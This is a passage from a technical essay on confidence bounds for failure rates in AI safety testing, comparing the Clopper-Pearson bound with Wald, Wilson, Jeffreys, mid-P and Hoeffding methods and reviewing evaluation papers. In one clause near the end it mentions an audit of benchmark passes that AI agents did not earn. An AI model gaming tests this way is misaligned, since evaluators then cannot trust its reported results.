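Wang and colleagues wrongly join steps of the proof with "if and only if", claiming that one event implies another exactly when the first is no more probable than the second. Implication does guarantee that inequality, but the converse is false. At R = 5%, a clean test has a probability of 0.6% and a test with exactly one failure has a probability of 3.1%, but a clean test doesn't imply a test with one failure. The proof is still valid because it only goes from implication to inequality. The same "if and only if" appears in the proof in *SAFER*, where Wang and colleagues apply the argument to the share of questions for which a set of sampled answers contains no correct one.

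The other slip, already noted in the derivation, is the equation that sets the distribution function at the bound equal to δ even when every trial fails. COIN uses it in step 1 to show that the distribution function is less than δ at any R above U, since the function equals δ at U and falls as the rate rises. When k = n, no R lies above U, so there is nothing to prove in step 1. A cleaner proof could treat k = n separately in one sentence, or argue from the definition of U instead of the equation, as the counting proof does.

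### A general version of the argument

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows how to limit a model's expected loss when some errors are more serious than others. Each trial has a loss anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of exactly 0 or 1 as in a pass/fail test, and R is the expected loss. The average loss over the trials no longer follows a scaled binomial distribution, and its exact distribution is usually unknown. The paper's Proposition 2 shows that an upper limit on the distribution function is enough to construct a valid confidence bound on R.

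Suppose that g(t; R) is at least as large as the probability of an average loss of t or lower when the true expected loss is R, and never falls as t rises. Write $\hat{R}$ for the average loss in the test. Then

$$U_g = \sup\{R : g(\hat{R}; R) \ge \delta\}$$

has coverage of at least 1 − δ. If R is above this bound, then g at R is below δ, simply because R is outside the set. The true distribution function is no larger than g, so it is below δ as well. From there the proof takes the δ quantile, with the same supremum as in COIN, and finishes with steps 2 and 3 above.

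The two proofs are therefore very similar. COIN uses the exact distribution function in place of g, so it doesn't need to compare the two, and it derives the first inequality from the equation that fails at k = n. Bates and colleagues derive that inequality from the definition alone, so they need no exception. They also use a single chain of inequalities where COIN uses double arrows. Their paper, the earlier of the two, is a better starting point for a reader who wants to check the guarantee.

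The duality between p-values and confidence intervals also explains why the Clopper-Pearson bound works. Bates and colleagues describe their proposition as a restatement of this duality, and Kabaila (2013), in *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability*, uses it to set out the method. For a hypothetical rate of 7%, the probability of two failures or fewer is 2.6%. This is the p-value for testing "the rate is 7%" against "the rate is lower", so a test at the 5% level rejects 7%. The bound is the highest rate that the test does not reject. It can be too low only if the test rejects the true rate, which a valid test at the 5% level does at most 5% of the time.

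The general version gives a higher bound because its g is larger. Bates and colleagues use, among other limits, the Bentkus inequality, under which the probability of a low average loss is at most e (about 2.72) times the corresponding binomial probability. Suppose 100 answers get severity scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.02. The evaluator can exclude a rate only if the binomial probability of two or fewer failures at that rate is at most 0.05/e, or 1.84%. This gives an upper bound of 7.4%, compared with 6.16% for two outright failures in 100 answers. The factor of e is unnecessary for pass/fail data, and Bates and colleagues advise that the exact binomial bound "should always be used" there.

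### Coverage at each failure rate

The guaranteed coverage is a minimum, and the actual coverage exceeds it by an amount that depends on R. Calculating that amount requires no simulation because there are only n + 1 possible results. The function below adds up the probabilities of the counts whose bound is at least R, using `upper_bound` and `binom` from the earlier code.

```python
def coverage(R, n, delta=0.05):
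    return sum(binom.pmf(j, n, R) for j in range(n + 1)
               if upper_bound(j, n, delta) >= R)
```

For 100 trials and δ = 0.05 it gives the following.

| True failure rate | Failures that make the bound too low | Probability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.95% or lower | none | 0% | 100% |
| just above 2.95% | 0 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 4% | 0 | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| 4.66% (the bound for one failure) | 0 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
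| just above 4.66% | 0 or 1 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 0 or 1 | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| 6.16% (the bound for two failures) | 0 or 1 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| just above 6.16% | 0, 1 or 2 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 7% | 0, 1 or 2 | 2.6% | 97.4% |

A graph of coverage against R has a sawtooth shape. Between one possible bound and the next, the same counts give too low a bound, and they become less probable as R rises, so coverage climbs. When R passes the next bound, one more count gives too low a bound, and coverage drops at once by the probability of that count. At 6.16% the new count is two failures, which has a probability of 3.7%, so coverage falls from 98.7% to 95.0%. Hofer and Held plot coverage for eleven kinds of interval with 50 trials and attribute the oscillation to the discreteness of the binomial distribution. They add smoothed curves to make the intervals easier to compare.

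Coverage is always above 95%, but it can come arbitrarily close. When the true failure rate is just above 6.16%, the probability of two failures or fewer is slightly under 5%, and it approaches 5% as the rate gets closer to 6.16%. So 95% is the highest coverage the rule can guarantee. At most rates, coverage is further above 95%, and the bound is wrong less often than the evaluator allowed for.

The excess coverage is largest for models with low failure rates, which are the ones safety testers hope to find. The lowest possible bound from 100 trials is 2.95%, so if R is 2.95% or lower, the bound is never too low and coverage is 100%. The excess is smaller in the middle of the range. At R = 50%, coverage is 95.6%, and the jumps in coverage are under two percentage points because the probability is spread over many more possible failure counts.

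A bigger test doesn't remove the excess coverage at low failure rates. With 1,000 trials, coverage is 100% for every R up to 0.30%, drops to 95%, and then rises and falls much as before, but with the jumps ten times closer together. The size of the jumps depends on the expected number of failures. When two or three failures are expected, each possible count has a large probability, so the jumps are large whether the test has a hundred trials or a hundred thousand.

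### No similar rule can give a lower bound

The Clopper-Pearson bound can have coverage of 98% or 100% when the evaluator asked for 95%, but no ordinary rule can give a smaller bound at any count and still guarantee 95% coverage at every R. An ordinary rule V assigns a fixed upper bound V(k) to each count k and never assigns a smaller bound to a higher count. If V has coverage of at least 1 − δ at every R, then V(k) is at least U(k) for every k.

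Suppose it weren't, so that V(k) is below U(k) for some k. Pick a rate R strictly between them. V never falls as the count rises, so V(0), V(1) and so on up to V(k) are all below R. If the true rate is R, then V is too low whenever the test shows k failures or fewer. Since R is below U(k), and the probability of k failures or fewer falls as the rate rises,

$$\Pr(K \le k \mid R) > \Pr(K \le k \mid U(k)) = \delta \qquad (k < n).$$

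So V is too low in more than a share δ of tests, which contradicts its guarantee. When k = n, the bound U(n) is 1. If V(n) were below 1, V would be too low in every test for any R between V(n) and 1.

An evaluator might decide that a bound of 6.16% for two failures is needlessly cautious and report 6.0% instead, with lower bounds for one failure and for none. If the true failure rate R is 6.1%, her bound is too low after any test with two failures or fewer. This happens in 5.2% of tests, which exceeds the 5% limit, so lowering the bound by even 0.16 percentage points breaks the guarantee.

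Statisticians associate this kind of optimality with Buehler and Bol'shev. It means that the excess coverage comes from requiring a guarantee at every R when the number of failures can only be a whole number. Any method that gives a tighter bound from the same count fails to meet one of the conditions, most often the guarantee at every R, as with the normal approximations in the next section.

A rule can also drop the condition that the bound never falls as failures rise, but the result would be of little use. Consider a rule that reports 5.8% for exactly two failures in 100 and 100% for every other count. Its bound is too low only when R is above 5.8% and the test shows exactly two failures, which has a probability of at most 4.8%. The rule is therefore valid, and its bound for two failures is tighter than Clopper-Pearson's, but it reports 100% even when the test shows no failures.

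The optimality result applies to the one-sided bound. It also applies to each end of a two-sided interval if the error is limited to 2.5% at each end separately. If the evaluator requires only 95% coverage in total, she has more freedom in how to divide the error, and Kabaila mentions an interval due to Blaker (2000) as one to consider in that case.

### Using a random number to remove the excess

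The remaining condition is that the bound depends on nothing but the count. A randomized bound breaks it. Kabaila describes a method that Stevens published in 1950: draw a random number v, uniformly between 0 and 1, and include only that fraction of the probability of the observed count. The bound then solves

$$\Pr(K \le k-1 \mid R) + v\,\Pr(K = k \mid R) = \delta.$$

For two failures in 100, v = 1 gives the Clopper-Pearson bound of 6.16%. A draw of v = 0.5 gives 5.58%, and as v approaches 0 the bound approaches 4.66%, the value for one failure. The randomized bound is never higher than the Clopper-Pearson bound, and its coverage is 95% at every R between 0 and 1, with no teeth. The random number spreads each count over a continuous range, and the discreteness disappears. (In passing, Kabaila writes that the chance of too low a Clopper-Pearson bound can be well above the permitted level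 at some rates. The proof rules that out, and so does a condition in the same paper, so the word must be a slip for "below".)

Kabaila calls these coverage properties ideal but records strong objections to using the method in practice. Two scientists with identical data would report different bounds because of a random number unrelated to the failure rate. Kabaila suggests a public website that gives each project one random number and keeps a permanent record, which would at least stop people from drawing again until they liked the answer. He adds his own objection, based on the view of many statisticians that an analysis should take as given any part of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown rate. The random number is such a part, and taking it as given leads back to a bound without randomization.

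Exact 95% coverage also requires the method to report a bound of zero after some clean tests. After a clean test, the left side of the equation is v times the probability of a clean test. If v is below 0.05, this can't reach 5% at any rate, so every positive rate is excluded and the bound is zero. One clean test in twenty would therefore yield the claim that the model never fails. The method can't avoid errors after clean tests. If R is one in a million, almost every test of 100 trials is clean, so a rule that is wrong in exactly 5% of tests must be wrong after some clean ones. The Clopper-Pearson bound is never wrong when R is that low, so an evaluator seems to have little reason to replace it with a rule that has exact coverage.

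Korn's (1987) version takes the random number from the data. Two failures among 100 trials can occur in 4,950 equally probable pairs of positions, which Korn ranks by how early the failures came. Failures in the first two trials give a bound close to 4.66%, and failures in the last two give 6.16%. Everyone with the same data therefore gets the same bound. But if the trials are independent with one failure rate, their order carries no information about that rate. Another ranking would work equally well and give a different bound, and Kabaila reports Senn's complaint that the ranking is arbitrary.

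### What the 95% does not say about this test

The coverage guarantee does not mean that, after a test with two failures in 100, R has a 95% probability of being below 6.16%. As the first section explained, Neyman's reason is that the probability describes how often the procedure gives a bound that covers R.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 models with 100 trials each. Unknown to the evaluator, 900 of them have a failure rate R of 1% and the other 100 have a rate of 8%. About 167 models will show exactly two failures, and all but about one of those have the 1% rate, so R is below 6.16% for 99.5% of the models with this result. If instead 100 models have the 1% rate and 900 have the 8% rate, about 27 models will show two failures, about 18 with the 1% rate and 8 with the 8% rate. R is then below 6.16% for only 70% of the models with this result.

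The bound after two failures is 6.16% in both laboratories. For a model with a true failure rate of 1%, the bound is never too low. For a model with a true failure rate of 8%, it is too low after three or fewer failures, which happens in 3.7% of tests. Overall, 0.4% of the bounds in the first laboratory and 3.3% in the second are too low, so the guarantee of at most 5% holds in both. But the guarantee applies to all the tests together. Among only the tests that showed two failures, the share of bounds that are too low depends on the mix of models in the laboratory.

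The proof shows that the result is a rare event under the true rate in at most 5% of tests, but it gives no way to tell whether a particular test is one of them. Wang and colleagues come close to the mistaken reading when they write that the result "cannot correspond to a rare (small probability) event" under the true rate because the evaluator has already observed it. Observing a result does not rule out that it was a rare one.

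The bound also applies to R, not to the failure rate in the next batch. If R is 5% and the test showed two failures, the bound of 6.16% is correct. But the next 100 trials will still show seven or more failures, a rate above the bound, 23% of the time. This difference affects COIN's experiments, which use the bound to choose a cutoff for a model's uncertainty and then compare the target with the error rate on held-out questions, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The results vary more on a set of only 218 image questions, and the paper reasonably attributes occasional excesses over the target to the limited sample. But an average below the target isn't a direct test of the guarantee either, because the guarantee concerns how often the true rate exceeds its bound.

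### The same number as a posterior probability

As the derivation of the bound showed, the improper prior Beta(1, 0) reproduces Clopper-Pearson exactly. Hofer and Held give the updating rule that a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k) after k failures in n trials. Two failures and 98 passes therefore turn Beta(1, 0) into Beta(3, 98), the distribution that gave the bound of 6.16%. So a person who really held that prior could say that R is below 6.16% with 95% probability.

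A frequentist will regard this agreement as a coincidence of formulas, because the coverage proofs use no prior and hold whether a laboratory's models are good or bad. She may add that the two methods no longer agree when every trial fails. The updated distribution is then Beta(n + 1, 0), which is still improper and has no quantile, while the coverage argument gives a bound of 1.

To a Bayesian, the upper Clopper-Pearson limit assumes a rather odd prior, Beta(1, 0), which favours models that nearly always fail. Hofer and Held note that the lower limit corresponds to a different prior, Beta(0, 1), which favours models that hardly ever fail. The two-sided interval therefore combines limits based on two priors that no one person would hold at once.

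For the upper bound alone, the pessimism lets an evaluator make a probability statement about R if her prior density never rises with R, meaning that she thinks low failure rates at least as likely as high ones. Her posterior is then the Beta(3, 98) distribution reweighted by her prior density times (1 − R). That weight falls as R rises, so it moves probability towards lower rates, and she can say that R is below 6.16% with a probability of at least 95%. With a flat prior the probability is 95.2%. The first laboratory above roughly meets the condition, since most of its models have the low rate, and its figure was 99.5%. The second doesn't, and its figure was 70%. Whether the popular reading of a confidence bound is safe therefore depends on whether there was good reason, before the test, to think high failure rates no more likely than low ones. An evaluator who picks models because someone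 has reported trouble with them doesn't have that reason.

Hofer and Held note that a Bayesian interval has exactly the stated coverage on average, if the average over R uses the same prior. The flat-prior bound is therefore right 95% of the time averaged over all rates from 0 to 1. But it is slightly lower than the Clopper-Pearson bound, and its coverage falls below 95% at some rates. After a clean test the flat-prior bound is 2.92%. If R is just above that, a clean test occurs 5.15% of the time, and each time the bound is too low. A Bayesian can reasonably accept the extra 0.15 percentage points, because under her prior, higher coverage at other rates makes up for it. A regulator who has to approve a model without knowing its true rate may prefer a bound whose coverage doesn't rely on averaging over other rates.

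## Exact bounds compared with normal approximations

Most error bars on a failure rate use a normal approximation to the binomial distribution. They are easier to calculate and usually tighter than exact bounds, but they don't guarantee the stated coverage. By the optimality result in the previous section, any ordinary rule whose bound falls below the Clopper-Pearson bound at some count must have coverage under 95% at some true failure rate. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the method. For 2 failures in 100 at a one-sided 95% level, the Wald bound is 4.3%, the Wilson bound is 5.9% and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 6.2%. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses neither the normal curve nor the binomial distribution, gives 14.2%.

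### The Wald bound

Imagine repeating the same test many times and plotting the estimated rates. By the central limit theorem, the plot approaches a normal curve as n grows. The curve is centred on R, and its standard deviation, which statisticians call the standard error, is the square root of R(1 − R)/n. A normal quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its centre 5% of the time. So in about 95% of tests

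$$R \le \hat{p} + z\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.645.$$

The evaluator can't use this as it stands, because R appears on both sides. The Wald bound puts the estimated rate in place of R under the square root:

$$U_{\text{Wald}} = \hat{p} + z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

For 2 failures in 100 the estimated standard error is 1.4 percentage points, and 2% plus 1.645 times 1.4% is 4.3%.

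The formula therefore makes two approximations. It replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve and estimates that curve's width from the same data. When failures are rare, the estimated width causes most of the error.

### Why the Wald bound fails for rare failures

A low failure count reduces both the estimated failure rate and its estimated standard error, and both reductions lower the Wald bound. Suppose R is 5%. The true standard error is then 2.18 points, but the estimate is 1.40 points after two failures and 0.99 after one. With the true standard error, the bound for two failures would be 5.6%, which is above R. With the estimated one, it is only 4.3%. The bound falls below R whenever there are two or fewer failures, which happens in 11.8% of tests at this rate, so the coverage is 88.2%.

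When a test finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the Wald upper bound is also zero, even if the test had only one trial. Unless R is zero, that bound is too low, and this happens more often with safer models.

| True failure rate (n = 100) | Failures that make the Wald bound too low | Wald coverage | Clopper-Pearson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 9.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 0 | 63.4% | 100% |
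| 2% | 0 | 86.7% | 100% |
| just above 2.64% | 0 or 1 | 74.4% | 100% |
| 5% | 0, 1 or 2 | 88.2% | 96.3% |

The two-sided version has the same problem. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the coverage of the 95% Wald interval rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. After one failure, the upper end of the interval is about (1 + 1.96)/n, which falls just below 0.5% at 592 trials. The interval then misses the true rate whenever a test has exactly one failure, which happens in about 15% of tests. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials and drops again at 954, when the interval for two failures stops reaching 0.5%.

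Textbooks usually recommend the Wald interval only under a condition, such as that the expected numbers of failures and passes are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues collected six such conditions from 11 popular texts and judged all six inadequate. Some depend on the unknown rate, so nobody can check them. Others can be met even when coverage is poor. With 40 trials at a rate of 50%, for example, the expected counts are both 20 and coverage is 91.9%. Brown and colleagues also proved that a minimum expected count of 5 lets coverage fall to 87.5% or lower, however large n becomes, and a minimum of 10 lets it fall to 92.6% or lower. The 5% row in the table above exactly meets the minimum of 5.

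### The Wilson bound

Wilson (1927) kept the normal curve but didn't estimate its width. For each candidate R, the Wilson bound uses the standard error that R itself implies, and it keeps the candidate if the observed rate is no more than 1.645 of those standard errors below it. The bound is the largest R that passes, so it solves the first inequality above as an equation. Squaring both sides gives

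$$(R-\hat{p})^2 = \frac{z^2 R(1-R)}{n},$$

a quadratic in R whose larger root is

$$U_{\text{Wilson}} = \frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} + z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 2 failures in 100 trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is 5.86%. It lies 1.645 standard errors above the observed rate of 2%, with the standard error calculated at the bound itself (2.35 percentage points). The Wald bound uses the standard error at the observed rate, which is only 1.40 points. With no failures, the Wilson bound is z²/(n + z²), or 2.63% for 100 trials, while the Wald bound is zero.

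Like Clopper-Pearson, this method keeps every rate at which the result would not be too surprising, but it measures surprise with the normal curve instead of the binomial distribution. At R = 5.86% the normal curve puts the probability of two or fewer failures at 5%, but the binomial probability is 6.3%. The difference comes from two errors that partly offset each other. The normal curve treats 2 as a point on a continuous scale, so it leaves out part of the probability of exactly two failures. Moving the cut-off to 2.5, the usual correction, raises the normal figure to 7.6%. The binomial distribution is also skewed at low rates, with a shorter lower tail than the normal curve, so the true probability is only 6.3%.

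The errors partly cancel, so the Wilson upper bound isn't bad for low failure rates. Its coverage dips to 93.1% just above R = 2.63%, where a test with no failures gives a bound below R, and to 93.5% and 93.7% just above the bounds for one and two failures. The dips remain in larger tests. With 1,000 trials, the deepest of these three is at about R = 0.27%, where coverage is still only 93.3%.

For the Wilson lower bound, the same two errors add up. After one failure in 100, the Wilson lower bound on R is 0.22%, while the Clopper-Pearson bound is only 0.05%. If R is just under 0.22%, 20% of tests show at least one failure, and all of those give a Wilson lower bound that is too high. An evaluator who wants to show that a model fails at least a certain percentage of the time should therefore not use it. This asymmetry also explains why Cai (2005) found that the one-sided Wald and Wilson bounds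 perform very poorly, which led Måns Thulin to leave them out of his comparison in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. For an upper bound on a rare failure, that verdict is rather harsh on Wilson, though fair to Wald.

### When failures are plentiful

Suppose 500 of 10,000 trials fail. The Wald bound is 5.36%, and the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson bounds are both 5.37%. Wald's coverage at R = 5% is just over 94%. An evaluator could use any of the three here with little practical difference.

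The number of failures matters here, not the number of trials. In both tests the exact bound exceeds the Wald bound by the equivalent of one to two failures (1.9 percentage points in 100 trials and 0.015 points in 10,000). That difference is trivial compared with 500 failures but not with 2. If only 2 of the 10,000 trials had failed, the Wald bound would be 0.043% and the exact bound 0.063%, which is nearly 50% higher, as in the 100-trial test. The normal approximation therefore still fails when a laboratory tests a very safe model on a very large number of prompts.

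### Agresti-Coull, Jeffreys and mid-P

Three other common methods fall between Wald and Clopper-Pearson in their construction. The table gives their one-sided 95% bounds. The last column gives each method's coverage when R is just above that method's bound for a test with no failures. Among low failure rates, this is where most of the methods have their lowest coverage.

| Method | 0 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 500 in 10,000 | Coverage just above the clean-test bound (n = 100) |
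|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 4.3% | 5.36% | close to 0% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9% | 5.4% | 5.37% | 85% |
| Mid-P | 2.3% | 5.6% | 5.37% | 90% |
| Wilson | 2.6% | 5.9% | 5.37% | 93% |
| Agresti-Coull | 3.2% | 6.1% | 5.37% | 96% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.0% | 6.2% | 5.37% | 95% |
| Hoeffding | 12.2% | 14.2% | 6.22% | almost 100% |

Agresti and Coull (1998) proposed adding invented results to the data and then using Wald's formula. For a two-sided 95% interval they add two failures and two passes, so 2 in 100 becomes 4 in 104. At other levels they add z² trials, split equally between failures and passes, which is about 2.7 trials for a one-sided 95% bound. The added failures keep the standard error above zero even when the test has no failures. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) checked two-sided intervals at every sample size up to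 1,000 and found that the best whole number of trials to add is three at 90%, four at 95% and six at 99%. However, the comparison covers true rates from 1% to 99%, and a safety test with 1,000 trials is usually about rates below 1%.

The one-sided Agresti-Coull bound is slightly above the exact bound after zero or one failures, and very slightly below it after two. At the low failure counts that safety testers hope to see, it is therefore barely tighter than the exact bound, if at all. It also lacks the exact bound's coverage guarantee, though its formula is simple enough to fit on one line.

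The Jeffreys bound is a Bayesian bound with a Beta(½, ½) prior, which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. It equals the 1 − δ quantile of the posterior, Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), and is the lowest of the reasonable bounds in the table. A user who accepts the prior gets a probability statement about R, but the bound loses coverage where failures are rarest. At R = 2%, a test with no failures occurs 13% of the time and gives a Jeffreys bound of 1.9%, which is below R, so coverage is 86.7%, no better than Wald's.

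The mid-P bound counts only half the probability of the observed result. It solves the equation for Stevens's randomized bound from the previous section with the random number fixed at one half. This removes the randomness but weakens the guarantee. If the bound excludes the true rate, the probability of fewer failures plus half the probability of the observed count is below δ, so the probability of that count or fewer is below 2δ. A nominal 95% mid-P bound is therefore right at least 90% of the time, and it comes as close to that minimum as possible after a test with no failures.

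Brown and colleagues presented the Jeffreys interval as a version of the mid-P interval, and the two are close. Thulin points out that a key step of their argument is invalid because it treats the inverse of a sum of two functions as the sum of their inverses.

### Shorter exact intervals

A two-sided 95% interval can also be shorter than Clopper-Pearson's without losing its guarantee. The shorter intervals limit only the total error, so one end can use what the other leaves over. Thulin describes what each gives up in exchange:

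- The Blyth-Still-Casella interval is the shortest possible, but its 90% interval sometimes sticks out beyond its 95% interval. Asking for less confidence can then add rates that the stricter interval had excluded.
- Sterne's intervals are nested properly, but the set of compatible rates sometimes splits into two pieces with a gap between them.
- Blaker's interval always lies inside Clopper-Pearson's and is nested as well. It can also split, and its upper end sometimes stays where it is when the evaluator changes the confidence level.

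None of this helps someone who needs only an upper bound. If a two-sided interval contains R in 95% of tests, its upper end is at or above R in at least 95% of tests, so it is a valid one-sided 95% bound. If that upper end never falls as the number of failures rises, the optimality result applies, and the upper end can't be lower than the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. For 2 failures in 100, a different two-sided interval could lower the upper end from the two-sided Clopper-Pearson value of 7.04% towards the one-sided value of 6.16%, but not below it.

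### Why Hoeffding's bound is never lower

Hoeffding's inequality (1963) applies to the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1. If their expected value is R, the probability that the average falls at least t below R is at most e to the power −2nt². Setting that limit equal to δ and solving for t gives

$$U_{\text{Hoeffding}} = \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The second term is 12.2 points for 100 trials, whatever the number of failures. (If the sum exceeds 1, the bound is 1.)

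For pass/fail data, Hoeffding's bound is never below the Clopper-Pearson bound. If the true rate equaled Hoeffding's bound, the probability of k or fewer failures would be at most δ, by Hoeffding's inequality. At the Clopper-Pearson bound, that probability is exactly δ. Since the probability falls as the rate rises, Hoeffding's bound must be at least as high.

The Hoeffding bound is far higher than the exact bound when failures are rare. At R = 14.2%, the real chance of two or fewer failures in 100 is about one in 30,000, but Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that it is at most one in 20. The inequality has to hold for the most variable quantity possible, a coin flip, and ignores how little the results vary when nearly all of them are passes. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) mentions the same weakness. The gap is smaller in the middle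 of the range. For 50 failures in 100, the Hoeffding bound is 62% and the exact bound is about 59%.

Hoeffding's bound can be used for severity scores, which don't follow the binomial distribution, but Gaffke's interval may now be a better choice. Abraham (2026) recommends it in *Exact, narrow and fast*. It becomes the Clopper-Pearson interval when the only scores are 0 and 1, and its coverage was a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas published a proof in 2026. Abraham calculated the coverage with 30 trials and scores of 0, ½ and 1, over a grid of 3,321 possible distributions. Gaffke's and Hoeffding's intervals both kept at least 95% coverage, with average widths of 0.27 and 0.47 respectively. Wald's interval had an average width of 0.24, but its coverage fell as low as 31%.

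### Average coverage or coverage at the true rate

Many statisticians advise against Clopper-Pearson, including Agresti and Coull, whose 1998 paper is titled *Approximate is better than "exact"*. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials and Agresti-Coull above that. These statisticians want coverage to be close to 95%, not necessarily at or above it, and they consider an interval that is right 98% of the time too wide. Thulin explains that they prefer to read "95%" as the average coverage over all possible rates, usually weighted equally, because the lowest coverage may occur at rates that nobody cares about.

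There is a case for judging intervals by their average coverage. Other widely used methods, such as the bootstrap (which resamples the data to see how much an estimate varies), control their error only approximately, and few people object. And if a research group publishes hundreds of intervals on many different proportions, the share that miss the true value will depend more on average coverage than on the worst case.

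Hofer and Held compared intervals using a single score, where lower is better. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty if it misses the true rate. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which it misses, so a miss of a tenth of a percentage point adds as much to the score as four extra points of width. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a flat prior scored best when all rates were weighted equally. When rates near 0 and 1 got more weight, the Jeffreys interval scored best for small samples. The Wald interval scored worst under both weightings. However, the score penalizes limits that are too low and too high equally, and penalizes small misses only slightly, and a regulator who has set a maximum failure rate may object to both.

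Thulin found that guaranteed coverage makes a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval about 1/n wider on average than the Wilson, Jeffreys or Agresti-Coull interval, which is one percentage point for 100 trials and a tenth of a point for 1,000. This difference hardly depends on the true rate or the confidence level. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is about 1/(2n) higher than the Jeffreys bound. When the rate is 5%, a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval needs 329 trials for an expected width of five percentage points, about 40 more than the Jeffreys interval. How much the extra trials matter depends on how long each one takes, which can range from a second for a prompt to a day of an expert's work.

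Thulin also examined how far coverage can fall without the exact guarantee. With 250 trials and true rates between 1% and 99%, two-sided coverage falls as low as 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti-Coull. Even with 2,000 trials, neither Jeffreys nor Wilson stays above 94%. An approximate interval can be adjusted by raising its nominal confidence level until its lowest coverage reaches 95%, but the adjusted interval is usually worse than Clopper-Pearson. In one of Thulin's examples, with a rate of 50% and a target width of four percentage points, an adjusted Jeffreys interval needs 186 more trials than the exact one.

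For safety claims, the defenders of the exact bound seem to have the better argument. The model under test has one failure rate, and a method's good coverage at other rates, such as 50%, does not make a claim about that model any truer. The low coverage also occurs at rates close to 0 and 1. Thulin grants that this may not matter to someone with no interest in such rates, but safety tests are about rates close to 0. If a laboratory's models all failed 2% of the time, 13% of its Jeffreys bounds would be too low, all of them after tests with no failures, when the laboratory is most likely to publicize the result.

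But if the trials come in clusters of similar prompts, the Clopper-Pearson bound can also be too low, by much more than the few tenths of a percentage point that separate it from the Wilson bound.

### Advice for AI evaluations

Wald's formula used to be the standard advice for language-model evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), writing at Anthropic, treated a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population and recommended reporting a standard error from the central limit theorem beside every score. A 95% interval is then the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This was a clear improvement when most papers only printed the highest number in bold. Miller specified that the benchmark should have many questions, and much of the paper concerns clustered questions and comparisons between two models, where standard errors are very useful.

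Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argued against intervals based on the central limit theorem because benchmarks were getting smaller. Difficult tasks with expert-checked answers are expensive, so a benchmark may have only tens or a few hundred questions. In their main experiment, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests at each rate for each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated this five times. With 100 questions, the theorem's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some of these intervals shrank to a point and others ran past 0% or 100%. In the running example, the two-sided Wald interval for 2 failures in 100 also extends below 0%, to −0.7%.

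Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a flat prior, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. Their evidence against intervals based on the central limit theorem is convincing and, if anything, understates the problem for rare failures. Only one in twenty of their simulated models has a failure rate below 5%, so the 92.5% coverage is an average that mostly reflects models that fail often. At a failure rate of 2%, the two-sided Wald interval contains the true rate about 87% of the time. However, their preference for Wilson over Clopper-Pearson relies on the same averaging, and it concerns error bars on a score rather than an upper bound on the rate of a dangerous behaviour.

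By 2026, evaluation papers had largely followed the advice. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of passes that AI agents hadn't earned, reports Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends them for evaluating agents that operate a computer and describes their coverage as close to nominal even with three attempts per task, but this overstates their coverage at some success rates. If an agent's true success rate is 6%, a 95% Wilson interval from three attempts covers that rate only when all three fail, which happens 83% of the time. With even one success, the interval starts at 6.1% or higher.

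*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) prefers Agresti-Coull, whose coverage never fell below 92.5% in its calculations. But it calls the extra width of Clopper-Pearson a "modest cost" and leaves the choice among the methods other than Wald to the user. The lowest coverage it reports for Wilson is 89%, with 11 observations and a true proportion of 95%. Wilson's coverage can fall further when the true proportion is closer to 0 or 1. With 100 trials and a failure rate just under 0.18%, the two-sided Wilson interval contains the true rate 83.8% of the time, because any failure puts its lower end above the true rate. Brown and colleagues proposed a modified Wilson interval to correct these drops in coverage.

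Official guidance has concentrated instead on which accuracy is being estimated. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, it shows that the usual interval, based on the standard deviation divided by the square root of n, is too wide for the fixed benchmark but valid for the wider population. It also recommends a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question and often gives narrower intervals, though it requires more assumptions. NIST holds that no single formula suits every evaluation, and evaluators should state which accuracy they mean before choosing one. The usual interval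 is valid only in the sense that it accounts for the sampling of questions, and it still shrinks to a point after a test with no failures.

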